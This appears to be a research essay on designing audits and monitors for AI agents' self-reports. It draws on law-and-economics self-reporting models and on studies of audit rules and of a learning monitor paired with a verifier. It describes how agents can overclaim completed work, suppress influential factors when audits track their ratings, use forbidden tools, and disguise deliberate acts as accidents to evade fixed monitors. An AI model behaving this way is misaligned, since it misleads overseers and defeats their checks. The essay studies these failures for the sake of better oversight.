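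The penalty for admitting a fault can be larger when an audit is more likely to find that fault. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction in penalty for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one once the police have a lot. If an agent left a file unopened, any audit of the tool record would show it, so the penalty for admitting it can be nearly as large as the audit rate times the full penalty. If an agent relied on a doubtful argument that no auditor would notice, even a small penalty for admitting it makes silence the better choice for the agent, although these are the faults supervisors most need to hear about.

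Supervisors could go further and reward admissions of fault. Kaplow and Shavell exclude such rewards from their model, although they note that they might improve the result. In training, rewarding admissions could teach an AI system to commit faults in order to report them, unless avoiding them earned a larger reward.

If examiners miss 25% of the offenders they examine, the expected penalty for silence falls to 0.2 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.6, and the charge has to fall with it. If they also wrongly convict 10% of the innocent people they examine, an innocent person faces an expected penalty of 0.08, and the system deters only acts with a benefit below 0.52. Since every offender has already confessed, everyone convicted after an examination is innocent. Likewise, if training made agents completely honest, every remaining penalty for lying would result from an auditor's error.

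Kaplow and Shavell also consider why real offenders often stay silent. The penalty reduction for confessing may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or the risk of detection. They may also not know that they did anything wrong, like a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is regulated. An agent that misread a proof doesn't know it made a mistake either, so a larger reduction won't lead it to report the mistake.

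### Which reports should a supervisor audit?

With several offences of different severity, Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should examine people who report nothing most often, and people who admit the worst offences not at all. If r is the charge for what a person admitted and R is the highest charge, the examination rate is

(R − r) / (s − r)

With s = 4 and R = 0.8, the authority examines 20% of the people who report nothing and 11% of those who admit an offence with a charge of 0.4. It doesn't examine anyone who admits an offence with the top charge, because they can't be hiding anything worse. This exemption assumes that each person commits at most one offence. An AI agent can make several mistakes in one job and admit only one of them, so a supervisor should give every report some chance of being checked.

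Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study claims that bring a benefit, such as an application for welfare payments. Their model also applies to claims about finished work. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reporting that it read a sample of the files, 2 for half of them and 3 for all of them. If an audit shows that the report is false, the agent loses those points and 2 more. An agent that read only a sample earns 1 by saying so. If it claims to have read half and the supervisor audits such claims with probability p, it earns 2 − 4p on average, which is no better than 1 once p reaches 25%. If it claims to have read everything, it earns 3 − 5p on average, which falls to 1 when p is 40%. The lowest claim needs no audits, since no agent gains by making it falsely.

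Auditing slightly too rarely can fail to deter any false claims. In an example by Das and colleagues, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2, and a false claim to the higher payment costs the agent 4 if an audit detects it. Every agent claims the higher payment when the audit rate is below 25%, and all of them tell the truth when it is above 25%. The supervisor's net benefit per agent rises from 0.24 at an audit rate of 24% to 1.87 at 26%.

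When the number of audits is fixed, more false claims also mean a lower chance that each one is audited. Suppose 1,000 agents report on their reading and the supervisor can run 200 audits. If all of them claim to have read everything, each has a 20% chance of being audited, and a false claim is worth 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 on average. An agent that read half or less could earn no more than that by reporting honestly, so nobody has a reason to stop. With 200 audits or fewer, universal overclaiming can persist under any auditing rule.

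Das and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, waiting for the reports before adjusting the audit rates brings no advantage when the auditor pays for each audit instead of working within a fixed budget. One assumption is that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. That is reasonable for welfare applicants but doubtful for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model and change their behaviour together after one training update.

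The optimal policy also sometimes allows false claims. If most agents have done all the work, catching the few that haven't may take more resources than it saves. Allowing false claims makes sense for a billing error but not for a report that a safety check took place.

### When honesty attracts the audit

Some audit rules make honesty a disadvantage. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question had influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, the factors might include a candidate's identity, lateness and experience. To audit a rating, the researchers changed that factor three times and measured the share of changes that altered the answer. The model's penalty was the square of the difference between its rating and that share.

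Suppose changing a factor changes the answer half the time. Three trials give only a rough measurement, so even the honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 per audit on average, while a rating of 0 loses about 0.33. If every rating is equally likely to be audited, the honest rating loses the least on average. But an auditor with a limited budget might concentrate on the factors that the model rated as important. If the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, a rating of 0 is never audited and loses nothing, so the model scores best by reporting that the factor didn't matter.

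Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always picks the report with the highest expected score, using measurements from 4,000 answers by real models.

| Audit rule | Honest ratings | Factors suppressed to zero | Factors inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the rating | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus for each audited factor that the agent reported | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
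| Independent of the rating | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row probably makes the agent look more honest than it was. Under the proportional rule, no report can score better than one that rates every factor zero, so the 63.1% of ratings that were honest are probably for factors that really had no influence. If so, the agent hid practically every factor that mattered. This conclusion depends partly on the researchers' assumption that an all-zero report gets no audits.

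The remedy requires no extra audits. In the simulation, when 10% of the audit budget went to factors regardless of their ratings and the rest still followed the ratings, about 98% of ratings were honest. The proof behind this result compares honesty only with hiding everything, but the simulation also allowed partial distortions.

This is consistent with the advice to audit some reports more than others. Kaplow and Shavell, like Das and colleagues, concentrate audits on the reports that benefit the reporter most, usually those that admit no problem. The proportional rule instead concentrates audits on admissions. A supervisor who audits only runs where an agent flagged a problem makes the same mistake, and should reserve some audits for randomly chosen runs with clean reports.

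Zhang and colleagues also had five Qwen and DeepSeek models choose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models almost always hid the factors under the proportional rule and were honest under the independent one. But the prompt told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this result mainly confirms that they could identify the largest number. When they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit rule, they chose the honest one much less often, and their choices depended only weakly on the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they hid more under the proportional rule, most clearly in a longer test with the two strongest models. The researchers didn't train any of the models, so the tests can't show how quickly models would learn to exploit the loophole during training.

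Some false ratings were probably mistakes. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered that a text didn't contain the information it needed, it attributed this to one paragraph out of ten, although changing any of the ten changed its answer. The audit may have been wrong too. It required answers to match almost word for word, so it could have counted a rephrased answer as a different one.

### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

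Random audits suit a supervisor who can check only a few runs. Li and colleagues check every run. They train a monitor alongside the agent and also give the monitor an incentive to find deception. The monitor must cite evidence when it accuses the agent, and a third model, the verifier, checks the accusation. The verifier gives the monitor a score of c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct all-clear, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. When the verifier confirms an accusation, the agent loses λ times the monitor's score.

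With these scores and a perfect verifier, the condition for deterring every deceptive policy becomes

λ × average score of the best accusations > extra evaluation error from deceiving

where evaluation error is the gap between observed and true return. In the software-installation example with 50% suspicion, the right-hand side is 1.5 per run, but only half the runs contain a failure to hide. The penalty for each hidden failure must therefore be above 3, and if the monitor caught only 80% of them, above 3.75.

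The same scores determine how much verifier error is tolerable. A correct output by the monitor should score at least c more than an incorrect one. If the verifier's errors shift average scores by up to ε, the correct output may lose ε and the incorrect one may gain ε, so the correct output still scores higher on average as long as ε is below c/2. A wrong verdict on an accusation changes the score by 2c, from c to −c or the reverse, so an average error of c/2 corresponds to an error rate of 25%.

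To keep the verifier's error within the theorem's limit, Li and colleagues had a program confirm that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, then asked the verifier to reason about whether they supported the accusation. The verifier rejected 8.8% of valid accusations and accepted 1.9% of invalid ones. Without the check on quotations, it accepted 50.6% of invalid accusations, and the agent ended up using a forbidden tool in nearly every run. These figures are averages, however, while the theorem's limit applies to every possible run and accusation. A verifier that is right 91% of the time may still always miss one kind of deception, and the agent could learn to use it during training.

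The three tests used agents that had already learned to deceive. In the role-playing test, a user asked the agent about a mistake it had made or an improper goal it had pursued. In another test, the agent answered questions with a forbidden source of correct answers available. In the remaining test, it shopped online with two forbidden tools available. The table shows the results for an agent based on Qwen3-8B.

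| Training | Deceptive answers in role-play | Questions answered without the forbidden source | Purchases completed without the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a monitor that didn't learn | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| With a learning monitor, Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| With a weaker learning monitor, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

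The role-playing figures are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points and the shopping figures by about 7, so with this agent, the advantage over the fixed monitor in shopping could be due to chance. The advantage was much larger with the two smaller agents.

Fixed monitors tended to fail when the agent produced a kind of deceptive answer that they almost never detected, and training reinforced it. In some runs, deception therefore fell at first and then rose sharply. Some agents learned to admit a mistake but present a deliberate act as an accident, which a supervisor could easily take for an honest report.

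The weaker monitor caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about as good. This is encouraging for supervisors who expect to oversee systems more capable than their monitors. But only the monitor was weaker, since the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the same model as the agent. Detecting deception was also fairly easy in two of the three tasks, where the record showed every use of a forbidden tool.
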